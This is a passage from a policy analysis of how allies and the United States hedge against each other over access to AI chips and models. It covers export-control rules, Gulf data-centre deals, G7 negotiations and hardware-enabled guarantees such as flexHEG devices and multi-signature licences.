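Hedging against a cut-off can make one more likely. In a hedging spiral, an ally doubts its supplier and buys protection, such as another country's model or a new security partner. The supplier's officials read the purchase as disloyalty and become less willing to share. The ally then thinks a cut-off more likely, so more fallbacks pass the break-even test and it buys more. Relations can worsen with each round even if neither government wants a break.

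The University of Maryland analysis warns that punishing allies for selective refusals, or for tactical contact with Beijing, risks reinforcing the doubts that made them hedge. It recommends commitments from both American parties that allies can plan around. Chatham House says that a country using American, Chinese and European technology together may attract suspicion from all three.

South Korea is the best recent test case. In November 2025 it agreed to invest $350 billion in the United States in return for lower tariffs, American backing for nuclear-powered submarines and a path to enriching uranium for civilian use. In January Donald Trump threatened to restore 25 per cent tariffs because the South Korean parliament was slow to approve the deal. In May Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, nonetheless held up South Korea's defence spending as an example to other allies.

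On 16 August, the day before the US and South Korean militaries began an annual 11-day exercise, Trump ordered the Pentagon to reduce it substantially. NPR's *Trump orders Pentagon to scale back joint exercises with South Korea* (2026) reports that he wrote that South Korea had answered "No thanks!" when he asked for help with the "denuclearization" of Iran. He also called the exercises expensive and hostile to North Korea, whose leader he was courting. He apparently did not consult Seoul, according to ABC News' *South Korea president stresses US alliance as many baffled by Trump order* (2026). The two militaries then ended the exercise early.

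The episode fits the first half of the spiral only loosely. South Korea had refused to join a war, which protected it from entrapment, but it had not acquired a substitute for American protection. Trump gave three reasons, and his wish to please Kim Jong Un might have been enough by itself. Japan refused him over Iran more quietly and escaped punishment, which the Maryland analysis attributes to better diplomacy. But Japan had also announced investment projects when South Korea had not, and cancelling any exercise with Japan would have pleased North Korea less.

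Seoul's response fits the second half no better. It called in the American ambassador, and two days after the order President Lee Jae Myung renewed his promise to take back wartime command of South Korean troops from the United States. Lee had already wanted the transfer before August, so the promise may not be additional insurance, though it looks like it. The cut to the drills may even delay the transfer, according to *Scaled-back drills cast uncertainty over OPCON transfer timeline* (Bahk, 2026). Lee also said he respected Trump's effort to open talks with North Korea and stressed the value of the alliance.

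CNA's *South Korea says Trump welcomes progress in US strategic investment projects* (2026) reports that by 23 September Trump and Lee had welcomed "significant progress" on the investment projects. EconoTimes' *South Korea Seeks U.S. Support for Investment as AI Ties Deepen* (2026) reports that officials from both countries agreed in November to deepen their cooperation on AI. There was no runaway spiral in the first three months, but that is too short a time to build a data centre or change a defence policy. South Koreans' confidence in the United States had also been falling since before the order.

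Another danger is that punishment appears to work. In early September a South Korean lawmaker said that Washington was pressing for more than the promised $350 billion, according to The Korea Herald's *US pressing Seoul to expand investment beyond promised $350 bln* (2026). In October Trump pressed Seoul over a gas pipeline project in Alaska. *Trump sees South Korea as a dependency, not indispensable partner* (Cronin, 2026) argues that Washington is confusing dependence with consent. It draws on classic studies that found coercion succeeds when the demands are limited and the target can comply without humiliation. An ally that meets one demand and promptly receives another has good reason to cooperate in public and hedge in secret, and outsiders would see little of the hedging for years.

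South Korea's memory chips did not protect it from the August order. The United States punished it in a field where doing so cost American companies almost nothing, and left the chip trade alone. Mutual dependence may have protected the chip trade, or perhaps nobody had thought of disrupting it.

### When great powers accommodate a hedger

One theory of great-power behaviour predicts that rival powers will tolerate a small state's hedging and try to reassure it, rather than set off a spiral, if its location or strength could tip the outcome of a war. Each power would prefer to have the state as an ally, but pushing it to choose a side is dangerous because it might choose the other one. Both therefore settle for keeping it from siding with their rival.

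The Netherlands before the First World War is one of the theory's two main cases. British officials thought that if the Dutch joined their side, Germany would overrun the country and use its ports. German planners wanted the Netherlands to stay neutral so that Germany could import food through it during a British blockade. Both governments courted the Dutch and mostly left them alone. The Dutch government took its neutrality so seriously that it did not answer when the head of its general staff asked which country he should prepare to fight.

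Singapore, beside the Strait of Malacca, is the modern case. The United States sells it advanced aircraft and rotates ships through its port without demanding a permanent base, while China trains with its forces and offers trade agreements. There have been lapses, as in 2016, when China seized nine Singaporean armoured vehicles on their way home from exercises in Taiwan and held them for about two months before returning them.

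Two cases can't show how often great powers behave this way, and neither country was a treaty ally. Singapore could move closer to either power, but South Korea and Japan fear China or North Korea too much to threaten to leave the American alliance, so Washington has less reason to court them. Washington expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme over its Russian missiles, despite Turkey's value to NATO and to the programme. The theory is also about military value, and it is unclear whether a monopoly on lithography or a large share of the memory market earns the same patience.

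Whether a supplier punishes an ally for hedging probably depends most on how much the punishment would hurt the supplier. Cutting an exercise saved Washington money, whereas a dispute over memory chips would delay Nvidia's deliveries. The kind of hedge matters almost as much. Officials can tolerate stored weights or a European model because neither would leave the United States worse off in a conflict with China. Chinese equipment in a defence ministry is harder to tolerate because it is closer to Turkey's Russian missiles. How openly the ally acts also matters somewhat, as Japan's quiet refusals suggest, and so does how the supplier makes decisions. An agency that consults its allies has time to notice what they could withhold, but a president who announces a decision on social media may not.

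On these grounds, the Netherlands should have a better chance of accommodation over ASML than South Korea had over its exercises, since American companies need the chips made with ASML's machines. The MATCH Act could soon test this. Its supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress expects to take up in December. If the act passes and Washington enforces it in full, ASML will have a strong reason to replace American parts wherever it can, and American officials will probably see that as disloyal. An exemption for the Dutch would be a sign of accommodation.

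## How the supplier state hedges against its allies

Supplier states also worry about their allies. When the United States lets an ally buy chips or run a model, it relies on that country to behave well for as long as the technology stays useful.

The most familiar danger is leakage, in which chips or model weights reach a rival through a partner country, with or without the partner government's help. A smuggled chip adds a little to the rival's computing power. Stolen weights are worse, because the rival gets a finished model and can copy it.

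A partner can also change sides after an election, a coup or a revolution. The United States had delivered 79 F-14 fighters to Iran before the 1979 revolution turned the country against it. Washington cut off spare parts, but Iran kept some of the aircraft flying for decades. Installed AI chips would also keep working under a hostile government, though they would become outdated much faster than the fighters did.

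A host government might seize a data centre on its soil while remaining an ally, perhaps in a dispute over money or to keep its own services running after the United States orders them shut down. A friendly partner may also use what it has received against the supplier's interests. Its intelligence service could use a powerful model to find flaws in American software and keep them for spying, or its police could use American chips to extend their surveillance of dissidents.

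### Ranks, licences, caps and conditions

Washington ranks countries by how far it trusts them, which saves officials from judging every shipment from scratch. But location alone is a poor guide, because a company in a trusted country may have a Chinese parent. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated a rule that has closed this loophole on paper since November 2023. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another state under an American arms embargo, wherever the company operates.

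A licence lets officials examine a particular buyer and set conditions, such as inspections or reports on who uses the chips. Officials can also approve a large order in instalments, so the buyer must safeguard the first batch to get the second.

A cap limits the damage if the officials misjudge a buyer. American rules set the cap in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or roughly 15,800.

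Ownership conditions give control of the machines to companies that are subject to American courts. If the US government orders a shutdown, an American operator in Bangkok has to obey, whereas a Thai operator might ask its own government first.

Keeping the model's weights at home gives the supplier the most control. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) compares a hosted model with a fighter aircraft, which is largely fixed once delivered. The developer of a hosted model can keep changing what it does, monitor how customers use it, or end the service, as Anthropic did in June 2026. The essay predicts that Washington will go beyond ranking countries and start offering allies different versions of the same model, some of them delayed or less capable.

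### The diffusion rule of January 2025

The Biden administration combined most of these instruments in its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, published on 15 January 2025, five days before it left office. According to the rule's opening text, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), American intelligence agencies thought advanced models could help amateurs develop weapons of mass destruction and support powerful cyberattacks. Officials also thought the same models could bring large economic and social benefits if vetted organisations ran them securely. The rule therefore tried to spread American AI abroad while deciding who held it and how much they had.

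It sorted the world into three tiers.

| | Eighteen favoured partners | Most other countries | China, Russia and other embargoed states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea | India, Mexico, Poland, Switzerland, Thailand | China, Macau, Russia |
| Advanced chips | No cap for companies based in the group | A national cap, with exceptions for small orders and approved companies | The existing strict controls |
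| Closed weights above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | No licence for companies based in the group | Licence required, and hard to get | Licence required, with refusal almost certain |

The favoured list, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), also included Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. It included neutral Ireland but left out Poland and several other NATO members. Officials were evidently ranking partners by how safe they thought the technology would be in each country, and treated an alliance as only one part of that judgment.

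Each middle-tier country could import chips totalling 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, up to 2027. A government could roughly double this cap by giving Washington security assurances. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year for a single buyer did not count towards the cap.

Companies could also avoid the national cap by applying for their own allocation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* lists the conditions, including rules on ownership, cybersecurity, supply chains and staff. A company from the United States or a favoured country could get permission to build almost anywhere, but could put no more than 7 per cent of its AI computing power in any one middle-tier country. An American company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States. These rules limited how much computing power any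 one host country could seize.

The rule treated weights more strictly than chips. A developer needed a licence to send the weights of a closed model above the threshold to any country, with an exemption for the favoured group. The rule did not cover open weights, since anyone could already download them.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule in response to complaints from the technology industry and other countries, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration rescinds rule limiting AI chip exports to foreign markets* (2025). The Commerce Department said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Even in Australia, which was on the favoured list, the United States Studies Centre's *The US AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) recorded strong criticism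 from allies, industry and experts, partly over the rule's vague language.

The announcement left the rule's text in place, but Commerce told its officials not to enforce it when the deadline came, and promised a replacement. The formal repeal came only in November 2026, and Morrison Foerster notes that it also removed the special export category for model weights. Allies therefore lost a published rule on which closed weights they could hold, although the June order had already shown that Commerce could restrict a model by letter. The diffusion rule had offended many governments, but under it they at least knew three years ahead roughly how many chips they could expect.

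### The chip rule of November 2026

By the autumn of 2026 the main worry was that Chinese companies were getting American computing power through South-East Asia. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a cloud company headquartered in Singapore, allegedly passed more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies through its regional subsidiaries. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with American inspectors. Earlier in the year, Indonesian officials raided its Indonesian subsidiary at the FBI's request and found unused server racks with the chips missing.

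The Commerce Department released its new rule days after the allegations became public. Unusually, the department said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

One part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the department considers more likely than most countries to let chips be diverted. The commerce secretary can add other countries. Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, provided the exporter reports the transaction. A Thai company building a data centre in Bangkok must now wait for a licence that an American company building there would not need.

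This exemption has a security rationale, because Washington can more easily inspect and punish an American company. It also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. The better hedge is now harder to buy, because a data centre run by a national operator, which an American order can't shut down remotely, needs a licence.

The other part covers remote access anywhere in the world. A Chinese company that can't buy chips may rent them in someone else's data centre, so the rule requires a licence for chips going to any centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies. That is about 760 H100s, which would need more than ten years at 40 per cent of their top speed to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so the threshold covers data centres far too small to train a frontier model by themselves. But developers can combine machines at several sites, and the rule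 counts centres that work as a single network as one. Centres that already rent this much to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. Recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower rank in the export-control system. It wants them to police chips on Washington's behalf, and early reactions suggest the threat may work. Thailand's vice-minister for commerce said her country did not want to be a transit point for American chips bound for China and would examine data centres more closely. Singapore defended its reputation and opened talks with American officials. Even before the rule appeared, Malaysia had begun checking whether imported chips had left the country.

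### What the Gulf states gave up

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia can offer money and energy on a scale that few partners match, but both do business with Chinese technology companies. Washington has used their demand for chips to weaken those ties and to attract investment to the United States.

The UAE's first concessions concerned its ties to China. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company chaired by the country's national security adviser, agreed to remove Chinese equipment and sell its stakes in Chinese companies before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The break was only partial, because the stakes went to Lunate, an Emirati fund that the same adviser oversees, and the state telecoms company e& continued to work with Huawei.

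In May 2025, two days after Commerce announced the end of the diffusion rule, the United States and the UAE unveiled plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts. The UAE promised to help pay for equally powerful data centres in the United States, in addition to the $1.4 trillion it had already committed to invest there over ten years. Based on Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate of a large cluster's power use, the finished campus would hold roughly three million chips. The diffusion rule would have capped the country at about 50,000, not counting those of specially approved companies.

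G42 is building the campus, but American companies are to operate the data centres, starting with OpenAI and Oracle. Early terms also reserved most of the chips for American companies. The UAE gets a large industry and computing power close to its users, but the companies that run most of the machines have to obey the US government.

Saudi Arabia offered mostly money. It agreed to $600 billion of investments with the United States, and its state-owned AI company, Humain, was to receive 18,000 of Nvidia's best chips at first and hundreds of thousands later. Humain also plans to build up to a gigawatt of data centres with the American companies AMD and Cisco by 2030. Saudi Arabia conceded less on its ties with China. Its state funds have kept investing in Chinese AI, and Huawei has cloud data centres in the country.

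The chips have arrived more slowly than the announcements implied. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips for each of G42 and Humain, if they met security and reporting requirements. Approving a first batch lets Washington see what happens to those chips before deciding on the next batch. The November 2026 rule restored a licence requirement for groups of countries that include the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

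Control over the installed machines is divided. The operator can lock out users, the developer decides whether to store model weights there and how to encrypt them, and Washington decides whether spare parts and new chips will follow. The host controls the electricity supply, the courts and the police. If the UAE seized the campus, it would have the chips but perhaps no usable copy of the best models, and it would lose its American support. Those losses would strongly deter a government that wants more chips next year, but they would matter much less to one that had already broken with Washington, unless the hardware would not run for a new owner.

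The conditions are also less useful against misuse by the host. An American operator can check whether a customer is a front for a Chinese company, but it may find it harder to object to an Emirati ministry using the chips for surveillance that is legal under Emirati law.

### Sharing results instead of models

A supplier can keep a model to itself and tell its allies only about the software flaws the model finds. The allies can then fix those flaws, but they don't get a tool for breaking into other people's software.

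For example, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced on 5 December 2026 that the two companies' unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the American government first, and they did not publish their methods or name the algorithms. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, published by The Record, reported that the United States had also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency. The agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms now in use, though it saw no immediate threat.

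Britain could therefore begin protecting its networks before either model was on sale. An ally without a briefing had only the public statement, from which it could learn that newer American encryption standards were safe, but not which of its current systems were weak. It could still start replacing old encryption, but would have a harder time deciding what to replace first.

Mathematical results suit this kind of sharing because an ally can check them. A mathematician can follow a proof without trusting the model that found it, and an engineer can reproduce a software flaw. The British agency's confirmation suggests that it had enough detail to do some of its own checking. An assurance that the model had searched Britain's power grid and found nothing would be much less useful, because the agency couldn't tell how thorough the search had been.

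The ally also can't ask its own questions, because the supplier chooses what to look for, which findings to pass on and when. The supplier's intelligence agencies may want to exploit a weakness for a while before telling even their allies. A finding can also be nearly as dangerous as the model, since a spy who learns which algorithm is weak knows where to start looking. The supplier may therefore share its most important results with only a few of its closest allies, the ones it would probably have trusted with the model anyway.

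### Whether controls drive allies away

The Megaspeed allegations are the best recent argument for supplier hedging. $7.5 billion would buy 150,000 to 250,000 chips at $30,000 to $50,000 each. That is three to five times as many H100-class chips as the diffusion rule would have allowed a middle-tier country by 2027. A rival could do serious model training with that many chips. But if the allegations are true, the chips leaked while a ban on selling to Chinese-owned companies was already in force, so another rule will help only if someone checks who is using the machines.

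Chicago Policy Review warns that if restrictions are too broad or unpredictable, allies may build their own systems or move closer to China, speeding up the alternatives the restrictions are meant to prevent. Reiners likewise thinks that chip controls under both Biden and Trump have strengthened European support for relying less on the United States.

South-East Asian governments have so far responded to the November rule by cooperating, which is slight evidence against the warning. But they have had less than three weeks to react, and a government considering buying from Huawei would be unlikely to say so while negotiating for Nvidia chips.

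The United States loses more customers to its controls when those customers can buy elsewhere. Buyers of advanced chips have few alternatives, and Washington has tried to keep it that way. On the day the Commerce Department announced the end of the diffusion rule, it also issued guidance on the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). Buyers of models have more choice, because anyone can download good Chinese weights. Washington can probably restrict chips for some years without losing many buyers, but buyers who lose access to a hosted model can switch to a substitute the same day.

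According to the Atlantic Council's *Digital sovereignty* (2026), the two sides of the European debate were evenly matched until recently. Some experts wanted to separate from the dominant American companies, while most national governments pointed out that Europe had few alternatives. Governments that stay with these companies because they lack an alternative may leave when one appears.

The design of an export control matters as well as its strictness. An ally loses little when Washington stops a Chinese-owned company from buying chips on its soil, but it loses more when its own companies need a licence that their American competitors don't. The ally can't easily tell whether the exemption is meant to protect security or to help American cloud companies, and either way it has a new reason to hedge.

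### The American case against digital sovereignty

American officials also try to discourage allies from seeking independence. In February 2026, a State Department cable signed by Secretary of State Marco Rubio told diplomats to oppose foreign rules that keep data within a country's borders, according to *How Trump's Data Regulation Crackdown Undermines Digital Sovereignty* (Görgen, 2026). The cable argued that such rules raise costs and cybersecurity risks and hold back AI and cloud services. A CyberScoop commentary, *No, it's not 'unnecessarily burdensome' to control your own data*, replied that modern encryption lets a country control its data without giving up innovation. The Lowy Institute sees the cable as part of a much older American doctrine that open data flows produce innovation, which in turn produces national power.

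Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, gives the fullest statement of the American case in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*. He attacks the idea, which he associates with the United Nations, that every country needs its own computers, data and models. He imagines forty governments each paying for a national champion that duplicates the other thirty-nine. In his scenario, the markets are too small for any champion to make money, and by the time they have copied last year's breakthrough, American companies have moved on to the next one.

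Helberg wants countries to specialise instead. He cites 5G mobile networks. The United States had no national maker of the core equipment, so American companies bought it from trusted allies and concentrated on the cloud services and software that used it. He says Pax Silica applies the same idea to AI, with one member supplying computing power and others minerals, talent or capital. Each country would keep the knowledge its firms gain from using AI, which he thinks is worth more than owning a model that will be obsolete within a year. He calls the ability to create new things "innovation sovereignty".

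His economic argument is strong against national frontier models, which are also the worst value among the fallbacks a dependent ally might hold. It is weaker against cheaper fallbacks. An ally stores open weights as a backup, like a hospital's generator, rather than to compete in the market.

The 5G example also supports his opponents' case. American networks could buy from more than one allied supplier, and Washington had worked to keep Huawei out because it thought a supplier's nationality mattered. A base station keeps running if its maker's government changes its mind about the sale, whereas a hosted model may not. The United States also had little to fear from Sweden and Finland, where the main allied suppliers are based, because both depend on American protection. Few buyers of American AI have similar leverage over Washington.

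Reiners objects that Helberg never addresses why Europeans want sovereignty. When Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, went to Washington to sign the Pax Silica declaration, he mainly asked for a guarantee of future access to advanced American chips and models, but he left without one.

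## Promises, contracts and technical guarantees

An ally would have less need to hedge if it could rely on its supplier's promises. But a supplier state can sincerely promise continued access and still have a reason to break the promise later, for example when a trade dispute makes cutting off access useful. The ally knows this, so it may hedge anyway. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

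### When a supplier keeps its word

A simple repeated game shows when a promise is believable. Suppose the relationship is worth *V* a year to the supplier in sales, political support and other contributions from the ally. In any year, the supplier can cut the ally off for a one-time gain, *G*, such as a trade concession. If it does, the ally never relies on it again, and the supplier loses *V* in every later year.

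Governments care less about later years than about the present one. Let *d*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the supplier gives to next year compared with this year. Next year's *V* is then worth *dV* today, the following year's is worth *d*²*V*, and so on. These amounts add up to *V* × *d*/(1 − *d*), so the supplier keeps its promise when

*G* < *V* × *d*/(1 − *d*).

If *V* is $2 billion and *d* is 0.9, the future relationship is worth $18 billion, and the supplier would not give it up for a concession worth $5 billion. But if the supplier's government has a one-in-four chance of losing office each year and does not care what its successor inherits, its *d* falls to 0.9 × 0.75, or 0.675. The future relationship is then worth only about $4.2 billion to that government, so it would take the $5 billion concession.

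Most governments care somewhat about what happens after they leave, so the example exaggerates the fall. But a change of government can also reduce *V*, because the new leaders may value the alliance less, so even an ally that completely trusts the present administration can't be sure of the next one.

The formula assumes that the ally leaves for good, but an ally with no alternative would probably come back. If it returned after a year, the supplier would lose only $1.8 billion, even with *d* at 0.9. The $5 billion would be worth taking unless the ally stayed away for at least four years. A fallback makes it easier for the ally to stay away, so some hedging can make the supplier's promise more believable.

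The game also leaves out mistakes. The June 2026 shutdown looks more like a hurried reaction to a security scare than a calculated attempt to gain something from allies. An ally needs some way to tell mistakes from betrayals, because treating every mistake as a betrayal would end a useful relationship, and excusing everything would invite real betrayals.

Woodward and Rogoyski note that AI developers earn a growing share of their revenue outside the United States, which gives them a commercial interest in keeping foreign customers. The June order overrode that interest within hours, so an ally most needs a promise from the supplier's government.

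### What a government could promise

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that dependent states seek standing assurances like those that governments already negotiate for energy and defence supplies.

Published criteria would set out which dangers justify restricting a model, who decides and on what evidence. An ally could then judge whether an order was a justified restriction or a broken promise. But Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish the framework for its officially voluntary review of new frontier models. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes similar uncertainty over the "trusted partner" programme, which lets companies use the most advanced models before the public can. If American companies can't tell who qualifies, an allied ministry probably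 can't either. Even if no list will foresee every dangerous capability, officials could still publish the procedure for deciding when to restrict a model.

Advance notice reduces what a supplier can gain from a cut-off, because the ally has time to move its work elsewhere. But a government that thinks a model is dangerous today will not wait 90 days. It could more easily promise long notice for trade restrictions and, in emergencies, give a prompt explanation and issue an order that expires unless officials renew it. The June order and the November chip rule both fell well short of this.

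A contract with a developer can require notice and help with switching if the developer withdraws a model for commercial reasons. But the developer must still obey an export order, and customers who lost Fable in June usually had no contractual remedy. A contract with the supplier's government could go further. Woodward and Rogoyski want the packages of hardware, cloud services and models the United States offers abroad to include enforceable guarantees of continuity and fallback purchase rights. Compensation would also help. If the supplier had to pay the ally $1 billion for a cut-off, the $5 billion gain in the example would fall to $4 billion, and even the government that might soon lose office would keep its promise.

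An exemption for allied defenders would let named cyber agencies, power companies and incident responders keep using a model when the general public loses access. It would also solve a problem Anthropic had in June, when it could not check its users' nationality. A developer that has already verified a list of organisations can leave their accounts open and close the rest. The supplier would still worry that each extra organisation could leak access.

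Treaties are harder to change than policies, and breaking one alarms a country's other treaty partners. But governments can withdraw from them, as the United States did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving the required six months' notice. A treaty on AI access would probably also have an exception for national security, the reason a supplier would most likely give for a cut-off. Britain's loss of American nuclear cooperation after 1945 suggests that a treaty should specify exactly what the supplier will provide, so that nobody can later read it as narrowly as President Truman read his promise, and that the legislature should approve it.

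### What allies asked for in 2026

The G7 summit in Evian, France, opened on 15 June, three days after the Commerce Department's order. The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked for an exemption for British citizens and companies, according to Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026), which relays a New York Post report. An unnamed American official called the idea "completely illogical", because the order was meant to protect American technology. That objection makes sense if the danger was foreigners obtaining the technology, but less sense if it was the jailbreak, which would have worked just as well for an American.

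Delegates also discussed a narrower scheme, mainly with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, around the opening dinner. Rose, Rinke and Payne (2026) reported in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* that it would exempt a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, from the ban. If Washington exempted Germany, every German hospital and ministry could plan on having access. But if it exempted companies one by one, it could leave out any it disliked, and the German government would have nothing to rely on.

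The Europeans argued that sharing would benefit the United States too. Emmanuel Macron said that denying allies the Mythos model was itself dangerous because they needed it to protect their energy, water and health networks, according to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*. In The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026), Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, points out that the European and American financial systems are interconnected, so a successful attack on a large European bank could hurt American banks.

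The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined the G7 leaders for a session on access to frontier models, which the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto describes as a first. The leaders promised closer coordination, and techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reports that they asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. They were still discussing the trusted-partner scheme on the last day. The organisations that Commerce exempted from the Mythos order nine days later were American.

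The European Union tried again when it joined Pax Silica in late June. According to Reiners, France had blocked membership until the EU received informal guarantees that joining would not oblige it to copy American chip export controls. But Washington gave no guarantee, even an informal one, of the access to chips and models that Roberto Viola had come to ask for.

Even the guarantee the EU got is weak. The MATCH Act would press the Netherlands to adopt many of the same controls by another route, without contradicting anything the State Department said about Pax Silica. The Pax Silica declaration itself is a political statement with no legal force, which the European Commission confirmed, according to an article in a Chinese state newspaper, *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026).

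Reiners argues that the United States could and should calm European fears by guaranteeing access. This looks like a small concession for models already on general sale, since American companies want to sell them anyway, but it may face a legal obstacle. If export controls were the only tool the administration had in June, a promise never to use them against allies would have left officials with no quick way to stop a model they thought dangerous, even at home. Officials could make that promise more easily if a separate law let them suspend a dangerous model for everyone.

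The EU may have another chance to ask, as Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that Washington now wants to turn Pax Silica into a wider economic security pact and needs European support to do so.

### Sharing that a supplier cannot undo

An AI supplier could give up the ability to take a model back, much as the United States gave up the ability to degrade civilian GPS signals.

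In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a device called a flexHEG for ARIA, a British government research agency. The device puts an AI chip and a small "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-proof enclosure. Everything going into or out of the chip passes through this processor, which can encrypt, sign or block it. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can also destroy the AI chip by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses.

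A supplier could use such devices to share a closed model as follows.

1. The developer and the ally inspect and approve the design, and the ally installs the devices in its own data centre.
2. Each device sends the developer a signed message proving that it is genuine and runs the agreed firmware, the built-in software that controls it.
3. The developer encrypts the model's weights so that only those devices can decrypt them, and sends the file.
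4. The devices decrypt the weights inside their enclosures and run the model. The ally's staff can ask it anything its safeguards allow, but they cannot copy the weights or remove the safeguards.
5. The developer cannot read the questions or answers, and the firmware has no command for taking the model back.

Petrie and colleagues call the result "irrevocable private black box access". It would protect the ally against a cut-off and surveillance, and the developer against theft.

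However, the guarantee processor may require new firmware at regular intervals, perhaps every three months, to keep security up to date, and stop the chip if none arrives. If only the supplier can issue that firmware, it can end the "irrevocable" sharing by withholding an update. Petrie and colleagues say that anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states could control the updates. They also describe a basic set of rules that could permanently allow certain uses. An ally should insist that running the shared model is one of those uses, and that the supplier cannot withhold updates on its own.

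### Licences that need several states' consent

The guarantee processor can also enforce an operating licence, a digital permit that lets a chip run for a limited time or do certain kinds of work. Suppose five governments agree that large training runs need their joint consent. Each signs the licence with its own secret key. Before a run starts, the processors check the signatures and expiry date, and block the run if too few governments have signed. When the licence expires, the work stops unless the governments sign again.

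Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a simple veto that would let each bloc of states disable much of the others' AI compute. A more targeted version would cover only training runs that push the frontier, or large new deployments. They don't expect governments to use these vetoes often. The vetoes are meant to give lagging states some leverage to persuade the leaders to slow down or share.

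A mutual veto would give a dependent ally a much faster way to retaliate than refusing to sell lithography machines. But the supplier would gain a veto too. An ally that runs its own data centre today can keep using its installed chips even if Washington objects, and it would lose that protection.

The number of signatures required determines whether an ally risks being cut off by the supplier or being unable to stop the supplier on its own. If all five governments must sign, any one of them, including the supplier, can stop the others. If any three signatures are enough, the supplier can stop an ally only when two other governments also refuse, but the ally can't stop the supplier by itself either. An ally that mainly fears a cut-off should prefer the three-signature rule.

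The United States has little apparent reason to agree to the stronger veto. Aarne and Petrie concede that such guarantees are "a big ask", because the leading state gives up a large technological advantage. They mainly have in mind rivals that might otherwise attack each other over AI, whereas allies have no such threat to give up in return.

### Who has to trust the hardware

The developer and the ally both have to trust the factory. The developer also has to trust that the ally's intelligence service cannot open the enclosure, and the ally has to trust that the device contains no hidden shut-off and does not secretly report the ally's questions.

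Open designs let experts from each country check the electronics and the software line by line, though hidden weaknesses can survive a review. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. The enclosure is harder to check than the software because the science of physical tamper protection is less developed.

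Two governments that don't trust each other could each supply a guarantee processor for the same device, which would lock itself whenever the processors gave different answers. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this might raise the cost of the security features from 5 per cent of the chip's cost to 10 per cent. The second processor would make secret cheating harder, but either government could still disable the device by making its own processor give wrong answers. An ally that mainly fears a cut-off could therefore be better off with a single processor that it has inspected thoroughly.

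Inspectors would also watch the factories and take some finished devices apart. Assigning devices to buyers at random would make it difficult to sabotage one country's order. If 1,000 devices were compromised, testing one device in a thousand would give a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of them. But a thief may need only one compromised device to extract a model, and the same testing would have only a 0.1 per cent chance of catching it.

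The flexHEG papers describe a design for a future device. In April 2025, Nvidia's chips had some hardware encryption, but it did not work across multiple chips, which frontier models need. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would add this. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the whole device is feasible, though they expect early versions to compromise on security.

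They also expected American export controls to speed up the work, because the diffusion rule would have required strong security in many foreign data centres that held controlled models. A month later, the Trump administration announced that it would end the rule. Developers still want to prevent theft of their weights, but they have less reason to pay for features that protect an ally from its supplier.

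### Joint custody of weights

Several allies might hold a model jointly, each keeping an encrypted copy on sealed devices in its own territory. They could also keep a backup and split its key into five pieces, any three of which would unlock it. Neither the supplier nor a single careless member could then decide what happened to the backup.

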